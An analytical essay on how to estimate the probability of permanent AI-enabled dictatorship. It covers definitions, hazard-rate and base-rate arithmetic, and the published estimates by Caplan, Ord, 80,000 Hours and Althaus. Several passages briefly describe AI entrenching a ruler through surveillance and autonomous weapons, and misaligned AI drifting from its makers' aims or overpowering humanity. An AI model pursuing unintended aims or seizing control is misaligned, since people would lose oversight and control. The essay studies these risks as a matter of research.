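# Permanent dictatorship through AI: estimating its probability and acting on the estimate

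## The outcome in question and the ideas needed to reason about it

Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule over all or much of humanity that lasts for centuries, millennia or indefinitely. No such regime has existed. Philosophers and economists have discussed the possibility since at least the early 2000s, usually alongside other global disasters such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Much of the current discussion is about artificial intelligence, because it might give a ruler ways of holding power that earlier dictators lacked. Several writers have estimated the probability of stable totalitarianism, and their estimates differ widely. Readers need a few terms from political science and probability to tell whether these writers disagree or are estimating the probability of different things.

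### Authoritarian, totalitarian and stable totalitarian rule

In everyday speech, a dictatorship is any government that its people cannot vote out. Political scientists use narrower categories. In 1964 Juan Linz described Franco's Spain as an "authoritarian" regime, a distinct and stable type between democracy and totalitarianism. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan compare regime types on four dimensions: pluralism (how many independent groups and centres of power exist), ideology, mobilisation (how far the regime drafts people into its organisations and campaigns) and leadership.

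An authoritarian regime tolerates limited political pluralism and often a good deal of independent business, religious and social life, most of it older than the regime. Its rulers share a mentality but no elaborate doctrine, and most of the time they don't try to rouse public enthusiasm. The leader's powers have no clear formal limits, but in practice people can predict fairly well what he will do.

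A totalitarian regime has destroyed almost all independent groups. It follows an ideology that promises a reachable utopia, pushes the population into a vast array of compulsory organisations, and disapproves of people who would rather stay at home with their families. The leader's power has no defined limits, and the elite is as vulnerable as everyone else. Of the nine men in Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five had been shot or had gone missing by 1937. Regimes this extreme are rare. Linz and Stepan used annual ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 1978 to 1987. Of the 125 countries that were not steady democracies, only nine had the worst possible score every year.

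Totalitarian regimes also tend to soften. After Stalin died in 1953, many Soviet-type regimes kept the party's monopoly on power and the secret police but lost their ideological fervour. Linz and Stepan classify these regimes separately, as "post-totalitarian". They think the change is predictable, because when a dictator dies, the people around him have a strong reason to make sure that the next one cannot kill them at will. So anyone who says that a totalitarian regime could last a thousand years is claiming both that it would stay in power and that it would not soften.

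The word "stable" adds the requirement that the regime last a thousand years. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a careers-advice profile by 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely to ruin humanity's whole future. An authoritarian regime could in principle last for ever too, but that would be a different event with a different probability.

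### Why a catastrophe with survivors counts as existential

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would do that, but so could a permanent tyranny, even with billions of people living under it. Bostrom's 2002 philosophical paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, a tyranny counts only if the damage it does is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He did include a stable and repressive totalitarian world government in his list of existential risks.

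In *The precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Lock-in is the usual term for a state of affairs, such as a regime or its values, becoming extremely hard to reverse.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition based on extinction alone, partly because it would leave out a regime that used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and kept most future people in very poor conditions. Under her working test, an event is an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She admits that this benchmark is contested, because some philosophers care far more about preventing suffering than about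 adding happiness, and others are unsure how bad it is if future people never come to exist. But she expects even these philosophers to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. That seems right, since a tyranny has actual victims. There may therefore be wider agreement that permanent tyranny is a catastrophe than that extinction is.

Greaves also points out an awkward consequence of including permanence in the definition. If a regime used AI to take over the whole world and looked unshakeable, someone living shortly afterwards still could not be certain that it would last. There would be some chance that the regime would collapse, and therefore the same chance that the takeover had not been an existential catastrophe.

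### The worry about AI, and the opposite view

According to 80,000 Hours, the totalitarian regimes that have fallen did so through some mix of three causes: foreign rivals defeated them, opponents at home undermined them, or the system did not survive a change of leader. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or these ones ended by lucky accident, because if it was an accident, a later ruler might learn to avoid it. AI could weaken all three causes. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into obedience. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, observes that a rebellion requires coordination among people who together have enough force. Automated surveillance could find these people while they were still talking. Autonomous weapons would free the ruler from relying on people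 who may balk, as officials in East Germany and Czechoslovakia did in 1989 when they doubted their right to shoot protesters. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to keep pursuing his aims after his death, with many copies and error-correcting software to prevent those aims from drifting.

The technology might also work against rulers. 80,000 Hours grants that new tools could make it easier for people to share information and support resistance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would demand of institutions, lists AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers, but its opportunities include AI tools that help people coordinate and make better collective decisions. Social media is a partial precedent. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* treats it as the most likely single explanation for the protests that broke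 out around the world in 2019, though it is not AI, and protests fall well short of a change of government. If advanced AI turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers never intended, and could overpower humanity, it would threaten dictators too, especially any who had already given it control of their armies.

### Some vocabulary of probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who looks at a grey sky and thinks rain is 60% likely has a credence of 0.6 in rain. A credence depends on what the person knows, so someone can reasonably be uncertain about an outcome that is already determined. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have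 to make decisions based on what they know.

Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Suppose a traveller's train is late one day in five, and that when it is late he has an even chance of missing his flight. The conditional probability of missing the flight, given a late train, is 50%, and the probability that both happen is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

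A probability estimate can change a lot depending on the conditions it assumes. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes in full, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for another thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of comparable cases. If seven of the last ten kitchen replacements on a street ran late, a family about to replace its kitchen there can sensibly start with a 70% credence in delay. But someone has to choose the class, and the last ten kitchens by the same builder might give a different rate.

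A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. An old boiler that has lasted until this winter might have a 5% chance of failing before spring. If the rate is the same every winter, the boiler's chance of lasting ten winters is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Similarly, a regime with a steady 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk is 0.1% instead, the chance of lasting a thousand years rises to 37%. Very long rule therefore requires the yearly risk to stay extremely low, which is why the argument about AI focuses on the things that used to bring regimes down.

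Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster can check her calibration within a season or two by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on about 70% of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Nobody can run this check on a single event that may be centuries away, so the best available substitute is to check the same person's forecasts on other questions.

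Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A cyclist whose £600 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen this year faces an expected loss of £30, which is roughly what theft insurance is worth to her. A small probability can therefore matter a great deal if the loss is large enough. Philosophers disagree about whether expected value is still a good guide when the probability is tiny and the loss is most of the value of the future.

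### Why an asteroid strike is easier to estimate

Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rate of about one collision every half a million years for asteroids and comets at least a kilometre across. He thought that wiping out humanity would probably take a larger body, perhaps 3 to 10 kilometres wide. Astronomers may revise those figures, but this kind of estimate is useful because impacts have happened before and human opinion has no effect on how often they happen.

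A permanent world dictatorship has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it occurs. Researchers can count coups or measure how long past dictatorships lasted, but they need an argument for applying those figures to a regime that rules everywhere and never ends. People also cannot learn by trial and error, because the first error would be permanent. Bostrom made this point about existential risks in general.

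The outcome also depends on human choices. Somebody has to want power on that scale, somebody has to build the tools, and soldiers, officials and foreign governments have to go along or fail to stop it. An estimate of the risk is largely a guess about how these people will behave, and many of them may not have been born yet.

Those people can also read the estimate and respond to it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and it suggests that some readers might work on the problem to make sure this happens. If everyone relaxed because the estimate was low, the estimate would be too low. An alarming forecast could also backfire. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could easily be paving the way for totalitarianism. Asteroid forecasts prompt action too, since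 with enough warning a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb might divert the asteroid, but astronomers can calculate its path before they consider the rocket. A forecaster of dictatorship has to predict the threat and the response together because each affects the other.

Some people conclude that they should not give numbers at all, but Ord disagrees in *The precipice*. He suspects that some of them prefer "the cloak of vagueness", and says he would love to be pinned down so that others can improve on his figures. Letting others improve an estimate is a good reason to state it, but doesn't show that it is right. We need to know how people estimate the probability of a permanent dictatorship and where their methods fail. We also need to know how such an estimate should change the money, effort and political caution that go into preventing one, especially if the probability is minute or no single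 figure is defensible.

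## Defining the event before giving it a probability

Two people who use the same phrase for different events can give very different probabilities without disagreeing. For example, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%, so the chance of both is about 0.1%. If someone asked him how likely a nuclear catastrophe was, either 5% or 0.1% could be a reasonable answer. Aird (2020) lists both figures in a public database of existential risk estimates.

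"Permanent dictatorship" is a less precise term than "nuclear war", so before putting a probability on it, a forecaster has to decide how much territory the regime must rule, how long it must last, when it must begin, what part AI must play, and whether the estimate should account for people's future efforts to prevent it.

### How much of the world, and for how long

The regime might rule one country, some share of humanity, or everyone. 80,000 Hours's definition requires rule over all or a substantial part of the world, but doesn't say how large a part is substantial. The cut-off matters a lot because states have ruled a quarter of humanity before, though without totalitarianism or permanence, and none has come close to ruling the whole world. The Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire at its peak had about a quarter of each. In the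 mid-1980s about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes, but these were many separate governments.

80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime in a single country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, because a regime entrenched in a great power could oppress a great many people indefinitely and influence decisions such as how countries govern space. Its share of the total population might also grow if it founded most of the settlements beyond Earth. And if AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, which 80,000 Hours treats as possible, and the state mistreated them, its victims could far outnumber its citizens.

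The required duration is just as unclear. 80,000 Hours describes stable totalitarianism in one place as lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity" and in another as lasting "centuries or millennia". A tyranny of three hundred years would fit only the second description. The difference affects the probability, because even a small, steady yearly risk of collapse makes a regime much less likely to last a thousand years than a hundred.

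Lasting for ever is harder still. If the yearly risk of collapse stays at any fixed level above zero, the probability that the regime lasts for ever is zero. For permanence to be possible, the risk has to keep shrinking, and fast enough. Suppose it is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves with each century after that. The chance of surviving every century is then about 82%. So anyone who gives a serious probability to indefinite rule needs a reason to expect the regime to grow steadily more secure. One proposed reason is that AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's aims without drift.

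### By when, and with what help from AI

A forecaster has to give the time window an end date and say which part of the event must happen before it. Caplan's estimate covers regimes that arise within a thousand years and last a thousand more, so a regime that arose at the end of the first thousand years would not have lasted long enough to count until about the year 4000.

80,000 Hours uses a window of roughly the next century. To compare windows of different lengths, Aird converts many estimates to a common rate per century. For instance, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. Aird converts the 30% to about 6.9% per century, the constant rate that compounds to 30% over five centuries. This assumes that the risk is constant, which nobody knows and which is probably false for dangers that depend on new technology.

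The forecaster must also decide whether AI must be essential to the event, must only be useful, or need not be involved. AI is essential to an AI-enabled coup by definition, since it replaces human supporters. A broader question would include a government that came to power by ordinary means and later used AI to stay in power. 80,000 Hours thinks that most and possibly all plausible routes to stable totalitarianism rely on advanced AI, so restricting the question to AI would hardly change its estimate. The restriction could matter more over a thousand years, because other technologies would have time to mature.

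The boundary between permanent dictatorship and takeover by misaligned AI is also unclear. Suppose a dictator leaves an AI system in charge of the state, and after his death it drifts towards aims he never gave it. One forecaster might call this his regime and another an AI takeover, so anyone adding up separate risks could count it twice or miss it. According to Aird's database, Ord gives about 10% to an existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" by 2120. His discussion of AI also mentions the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems, and it isn't clear whether the 10% includes such misuse.

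### Whether people will respond

In a passage that Aird reproduces, Ord writes that his risk estimates include the possibility that "we get our act together and start taking these risks very seriously". Forecasts of risk often assume business as usual instead, meaning that people's concern and spending stay at current levels. That assumption would have made Ord's figures substantially higher, but he thinks they would then have overstated the danger. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. One bullet in six chambers matches his estimate of about 1 in 6 for all existential risk by 2120. Aird notes that two bullets might suggest 2 in 6 under business as usual, but he isn't sure that Ord meant the image as an estimate.

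Aird's figures for the AI researcher Rohin Shah allow a cleaner comparison. Aird lists him at about 5% for an existential catastrophe in which AI systems work against humans, and about 10% if longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, make no additional effort to prevent it. Aird warns that he took both figures from remarks that Shah may not have meant very literally. Taken literally, they mean Shah expects this effort to halve the risk.

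A probability estimate that takes into account expected efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship is the right one for a bet. It is a poor guide to whether those efforts are worth making, because the probability may be low only if other people do the work. That decision requires one estimate with the efforts and another without them. 80,000 Hours gives a low estimate partly because it expects resistance, but it doesn't estimate the probability without that resistance.

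### From a coup to a world regime

If a definition requires a regime to control more territory or last longer, and nothing else changes, the probability of the event must fall or stay the same. A regime that rules the whole world for a thousand years also rules every large country for that time, so lasting world rule cannot be more probable than lasting rule over at least one large country. Similarly, a regime that lasts a thousand years must first last a decade, so a thousand-year regime cannot be more probable than one that lasts at least a decade.

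An AI-enabled coup requires much less than either kind of lasting rule. The plotters might take the capital with autonomous weapons and lose it within a year because they quarrelled, their systems failed or foreign governments intervened. Even if they ruled at home for centuries, they might never conquer rivals with nuclear weapons and good AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in a great power this century, that one such coup in ten leads to centuries of national rule, and that one in ten of those regimes goes on to rule the world. The probabilities are then 10% for a coup, 1% for a coup that leads to lasting national rule, and 0.1% for a coup that leads to lasting world rule. People could describe any of these as the chance of an AI dictatorship.

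The probability of lasting dictatorship could be higher than the probability of a coup, because some lasting dictatorships would not begin with one. 80,000 Hours describes two such routes. A totalitarian government already in control of a large country could invent, buy, copy or steal the technology and use it to entrench itself, or international institutions could gain power for good reasons and then fall into the wrong hands.

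### Caplan's 5%

Few estimates are as clear about territory, duration and window as the one by Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His 5%, for a world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years and lasts a thousand or more, is his unconditional probability, "given all the information I now have", so it includes whatever resistance he expects. He then gives four conditional probabilities:

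- 3% if genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate but people keep their reproductive freedom.
- 10% if the same technology arrives with extensive government regulation.
- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease during the thousand years.
- 25% if the number of countries falls to one.

None of these conditions mentions AI. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan named AI among the book's many "conceivable horrors" and wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause. His 5% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of dictatorship through AI, though it may include some such cases.

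Genetic screening presumably matters because a government that controlled reproduction could select for obedience. But the choice between freedom and regulation changes his estimate only about threefold, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250, so his 5% depends mostly on how likely he thinks the world is to unite under one government.

We can check whether the figures fit together. Let *w* be the probability that the number of countries falls to one, and *s* the probability that it does not fall at all. In the remaining cases the number falls but stays above one, and Caplan gives no figure for those, so call it *m*. Then

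0.05 = 0.25*w* + 0.001*s* + *m*(1 − *w* − *s*).

None of the terms can be negative, so 0.25*w* cannot exceed 0.05, and *w* cannot exceed 20%. If *m* is at least 0.1%, which seems reasonable, the limit is about 19.7%. *w* may well be lower. If there were a 50% chance of ending up with fewer countries but more than one, and a 2% chance of the regime in that case, *w* would be about 16%.

So Caplan's figures are consistent only if he thinks the chance of a single world state arising within a thousand years is about 1 in 5 or less. This is useful because readers may find it easier to judge the chance of world government than of permanent tyranny. Someone who accepts his 25% but gives a single world state a 50% chance should put the overall risk at 12.5% or more.

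The 0.1% is a little odd, because it is hard to see how a world government could exist if the number of independent countries never decreases, unless they are independent only on paper. Under a strict reading, a world government leaves exactly one country, so the 0.1% should be zero and *w* is exactly 20%. In a quarter of the futures with a world government, that government is totalitarian for at least a thousand years. In the rest, it stays free, or is tyrannical but falls sooner.

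Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, whereas most other forecasters use a century. If the risk *h* is the same in every century, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.95, and *h* is about 0.5%. That figure is a unit conversion, not a forecast Caplan made. There are good reasons to doubt that the risk is constant. The world has many independent countries today, and on Caplan's figures the danger is tiny unless that number falls, which suggests a low risk now and a higher one later if countries merge. But if AI makes permanent rule possible within decades, much of the danger might fall in this century, before other people have built defences. Putting half of Caplan's 5% in the first century would make the figure for that century 2.5%, five times the constant-rate answer.

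An older profile by 80,000 Hours changes the meaning of Caplan's estimate by reporting it as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" within the next thousand years. A regime that fell after twelve hundred years would meet Caplan's definition, but it would not be perpetual. His probability for perpetual totalitarianism should therefore be below 5%, unless every regime that lasts a thousand years goes on to last forever.

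### Ruling part of the future

David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, objects to the focus on regimes that control everything. He was responding to a version of the 80,000 Hours article that, by his account, put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future, but thinks one is considerably more likely to control a non-trivial share of it.

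The disagreement is partly about whether other countries would resist. 80,000 Hours argues that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most other countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. Althaus replies that autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did, and he sees a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Democracies might also decide that intervening isn't worth it, or that they should respect other countries' sovereignty. If defence is easier than attack, the world could stay divided for a very long time.

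Althaus roughly estimates that autocracies produce 20 to 25% of the world's economic output. A naive extrapolation would give a coalition of them the same share of humanity's future, provided they never reformed. That is a big assumption, since totalitarian regimes have tended to soften. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, and Althaus accepts that life under such a coalition might involve fairly little suffering. He worries more about religious or political fanatics who refuse to reconsider their beliefs and think that their enemies deserve to suffer. He suggests a probability of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. He doesn't derive this figure, and says that he hasn't thought much about the question.

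The objection is still a good one, because a partial loss can matter more than a total loss if it is much more probable. Suppose the harm is proportional to the share of the future that the regime controls. A 1% chance of losing a fifth of the future is then an expected loss of 0.2% of it. A 1 in 30,000 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of roughly 0.003%, about sixty times smaller. A forecaster who estimates only the probability of world rule could therefore miss most of the expected loss.

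### The published figures

Very few people have published a probability for this kind of outcome. In May 2020, the main sheet of Aird's database had more than fifty estimates under headings such as AI, nuclear war and climate change, but no heading for dystopia and no entry for Caplan. Many of the estimates cover only extinction, so they exclude a dictatorship with survivors.

The nearest entry is Ord's estimate of about a 2% chance of existential catastrophe from "other anthropogenic risks" by 2120, a category that groups dystopias with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Aird also records that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong considered "Future Bad Global Governance" in 2015 and concluded that nobody could quantify its chance of having "infinite impact", which they defined as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation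 without recovery. That definition excludes a dictatorship that keeps civilisation running.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge hosts a page that combines Aird's database with the literature review he built on. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled that review for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), in which they complain that researchers often repeat claims from poorly executed studies when better estimates exist. For permanent dictatorship, researchers have few estimates to choose from.

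80,000 Hours announced its article in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (August 2024). When it posted a copy online as *Stable totalitarianism*, it noted that it had already revised the text after feedback. The article's current estimate is 0.3%, the product of three rough guesses.

| Source | Date | Probability | Event | Territory | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 2008 | 5% | Totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years or more | The world | Arises within 1,000 years |
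| Ord | 2020 | About 2% | Existential catastrophe from a group of risks that includes dystopia | Humanity's whole potential | By 2120 |
| 80,000 Hours, as Althaus reports it | 2024 | About 1 in 30,000 | Totalitarian regime that keeps control indefinitely | The world | None in his report |
| 80,000 Hours, current version | 2024, since revised | 0.3% | Ruler gains a decisive advantage and entrenches his rule | Unclear: the world, a large part of it or one large country | Roughly the next century |
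| Althaus | Reply to the 2024 article | Perhaps more than 1% | Totalitarian or fanatical regime that causes vast suffering indefinitely | A non-trivial share of the future | None |

CSER advises forecasters to be as precise as possible, and not to combine estimates without checking how they might interact. The probabilities in this table are for different events, so averaging them would not give the probability of any event. The estimates are also not independent, because 80,000 Hours cites Caplan and Althaus was replying to 80,000 Hours.

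The two figures from 80,000 Hours differ by a factor of about ninety, but they may not describe the same event. Althaus describes the lower figure as the chance of indefinite rule over the world. The current article lists the loss of "one large country" among the ways stable totalitarianism could happen. However, the last step of its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime that wanted to rule only its own country might not need.

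Assuming a constant hazard rate, Caplan's estimate is 0.5% per century, which looks close to 80,000 Hours' current 0.3%. But Caplan's definition is stricter about scope, because it requires rule over the whole world, while 80,000 Hours may be counting single countries. It is also looser about duration, because the regime needs to last only a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours sometimes means forever. Neither event contains the other, so neither figure sets an upper or lower limit on the other.

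## What history says about how often tyrannies arise and how long they last

History has no examples of a permanent world dictatorship, but forecasters can count ordinary dictatorships and look up how long they lasted. To turn these counts into a base rate, they have to choose which cases are comparable. People disagree about that choice because no ordinary dictatorship is permanent, and permanence is the feature that matters most.

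Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses comparisons with past cases to estimate the probability of another unprecedented disaster, the extinction of humanity by superhuman AI before 2070. The comparisons include animal species that died out after humans arrived, faulty consumer products, and earlier inventions that seemed threatening. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the comparisons. He calls the exercise rough and acknowledges the common complaint that it leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues for its favourite comparison. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. We can't expect much more from the exercise when we apply it to permanent dictatorship.

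### How common autocracy is now

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, has more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries' political institutions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types as of the end of 2025. Of the two autocratic types, an electoral autocracy holds elections that fall well short of free and fair, while a closed autocracy doesn't let rival parties compete for power.

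| Type of regime | Countries | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |

V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 74% of the world's people, or 6 billion, live in the autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Thirteen of the democracies are so close to the dividing line that they might be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. The classification of a single country can change the population share substantially. India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's people.

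Autocracy is common by these figures, but they are a poor guide to totalitarianism, because most autocracies, even closed ones, are much less extreme than the regimes that Linz and Stepan call totalitarian. A count taken on one date also doesn't show whether there are many short dictatorships or a few long ones. There would be about 92 autocracies at any time if two countries a year became autocracies and stayed that way for an average of 46 years, or if one country did so every two years and stayed that way for an average of 184 years. Nord and colleagues report that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, but many of the 44 are still democracies and some may recover.

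Critics have also questioned whether the decline is real. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts who believe democracy is failing worldwide mark down the countries they rate. V-Dem combines these ratings, so the global decline it reports would partly reflect its experts' pessimism.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested whether gloom about democracy worldwide makes V-Dem's experts more negative about their own countries. Of the 334 experts surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. Roughly half were asked about the global trend first, and the rest about the trend in their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the first group rated their own countries 0.31 on average and the second 0.35, a gap that could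 easily be chance. The order did affect answers to a question about restaurants, which the researchers had included as a topic unrelated to democracy. Experts asked about the global trend first gave their country's restaurants 0.63, against 0.71 in the other group.

So bad news can influence experts' answers, but perhaps less on their own subject. The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate bias, because the 95% confidence interval for the democracy question runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. Only about 20% of the experts took part, and they volunteered. Reminding pessimists of something they already believe is also a weak test of how that belief affects their ratings. But Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had given, and estimated that replacing this mostly pessimistic panel with an equally optimistic one would change the typical trend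 by only about 3% of the scale. If that is right, pessimism can't account for much of the decline.

### What a record without a single case implies

A forecaster could ignore national dictatorships and start from the fact that no totalitarian regime has ever ruled the world. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from a run of years without it. The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance *p* every year, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before looking at the evidence.

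For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* years without it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more quiet years after *n* quiet ones:

P(*m* more years without the event) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

States have existed for roughly 5,000 years. With *n* = 5,000 and *m* = 100, the chance of another century without a world tyranny is 5,001/5,101, which leaves a risk of about 2%. If we start counting in 1900 instead, *n* is 126 and the risk is about 44%.

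Both answers use the same evidence, which is that there have been no cases. With no cases, only the length of the record can vary in the formula, so the answer depends on the starting date. Choosing that date means deciding when the event first became possible. Earlier years should be left out because they are not evidence about the odds, just as someone who has never bought a lottery ticket learns nothing from never having won. For most of the past 5,000 years, no ruler could have governed the whole world. Genghis Khan, for example, did not know that the Americas existed. The year 1900 is a reasonable place to start for someone who thinks that totalitarian rule needs railways, radio and mass political parties. But if the event needs advanced AI, the count starts about now, and with *n* = 0 the formula gives an absurd 99% risk for the next century.

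The absurd result comes from treating all values of *p* as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of world tyranny in the very first year. For events that have never happened, Freitas-Groff instead uses a starting assumption that gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1 (the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution). Applying it to world tyranny cuts the risk to about 1% with 5,000 years of history and 25% with the record since 1900. He warns that the starting assumption matters a great deal in such cases. His own estimate of the chance that a threatening new invention wipes out humanity ranges from about 0.6% to 6%, depending partly on whether he counts past inventions one by one or in broad categories.

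A forecaster would be right not to bet on either 2% or 44%. Still, the rule shows that a long record without a world tyranny doesn't make the risk negligible. It covers only whether such a regime arises, so we have to go back to ordinary regimes to estimate how long one might last.

### How long regimes and states have lasted

Few totalitarian regimes have existed, and scholars disagree about which governments qualify. Five well-known cases show the difficulty.

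| Regime | Years in power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | Softened after Stalin died in 1953, then collapsed from within |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Foreign armies defeated it |
| North Korea | 1948 to the present | The founder's grandson rules |
| Communist China | 1949 to the present | Softened after Mao died in 1976, but the party still rules |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1979 | Vietnam invaded |

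By 2026 these five regimes had ruled for a combined 245 years or so, and three had fallen, which is a hazard rate of about 1.2% a year. But a regime that softens has stopped being totalitarian even if the same party stays in power. If we count the deaths of Stalin and Mao as endings, there are four endings in about 157 years, or 2.5% a year.

Adding the communist governments of Eastern Europe would raise the number of endings, but most of those governments fell within a few months of each other once Moscow stopped propping them up, so treating them as separate cases would count one cause many times. Including North Korea lowers the second rate, which would be about 5% without it, because North Korea has survived two changes of leader and contributes half of the 157 years.

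Historians have far more data on states than on totalitarian regimes. Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset, which he describes in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Hobson (2024), gives start and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE up to 2021. Kemp believes it is the largest collection of its kind, but he calls it a work in progress, mostly because experts rarely define the end of a state. Some of the endings he records are complete collapses, while others are changes of regime, such as Rome's change from a republic to an empire or a warlord's replacement of one Chinese dynasty with another. A forecaster who counted all these endings as escapes from tyranny would overestimate how fragile tyranny is, because some of them only replaced one despot with another.

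Kemp also left out 30 societies, either because he doubted they were states or because he could not date them well. One of them is the Papal States, which by the usual dates lasted more than a thousand years. A few omissions like this would hardly change an average, but they could badly distort an estimate of how many states survive for a millennium.

Kemp found only two studies of whether states become less likely to end as they age. Samuel Arbesman looked at 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that their risk of ending was constant, so a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end as a 20-year-old one. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties instead found a power law, in which a dynasty's yearly risk falls the longer it lasts. Under one simple power law, in which doubling the time halves the number of survivors, a tenth of the dynasties that reached 100 years would reach 1,000. Both studies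 are too small to show much about survival over a thousand years, and neither is about totalitarian regimes.

### A thousand years at a constant risk

Suppose Arbesman's finding holds for totalitarian regimes, and take a hazard rate of 2% a year, which lies between the two rates from the five cases. The chance of lasting a thousand years, as Caplan's definition requires, is

0.98^1000 ≈ 0.0000000017,

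or about 2 in a billion. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly hazard *h* has to satisfy (1 − *h*)^1000 = 0.5, which gives *h* ≈ 0.07%. This is about a thirtieth of 2%. Whether a totalitarian regime could plausibly last a thousand years therefore depends on whether AI, or something else, can cut the yearly risk of collapse by a factor of about thirty.

The estimate of 2 in a billion is highly sensitive to the annual rate. At 1.2% a year the chance is about 6 in a million, and at 2.5% it is about 1 in 100 billion, a difference of more than 500,000-fold. Which rate is right depends partly on whether China stopped being totalitarian in 1976, which is disputed.

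More importantly, nobody should be certain of the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that future totalitarian regimes will face the same 2% annual risk of ending as past ones, but gives a 1% chance that AI will reduce it to 0.01%. At the lower rate, a regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. Her overall probability is therefore about 0.9%, roughly five million times higher than if she had used 2% alone. Almost all of it comes from the scenario she thinks is unlikely. A thousand-year forecast therefore depends much less on the average lifespan of past dictatorships than on the probability we give to AI breaking the pattern.

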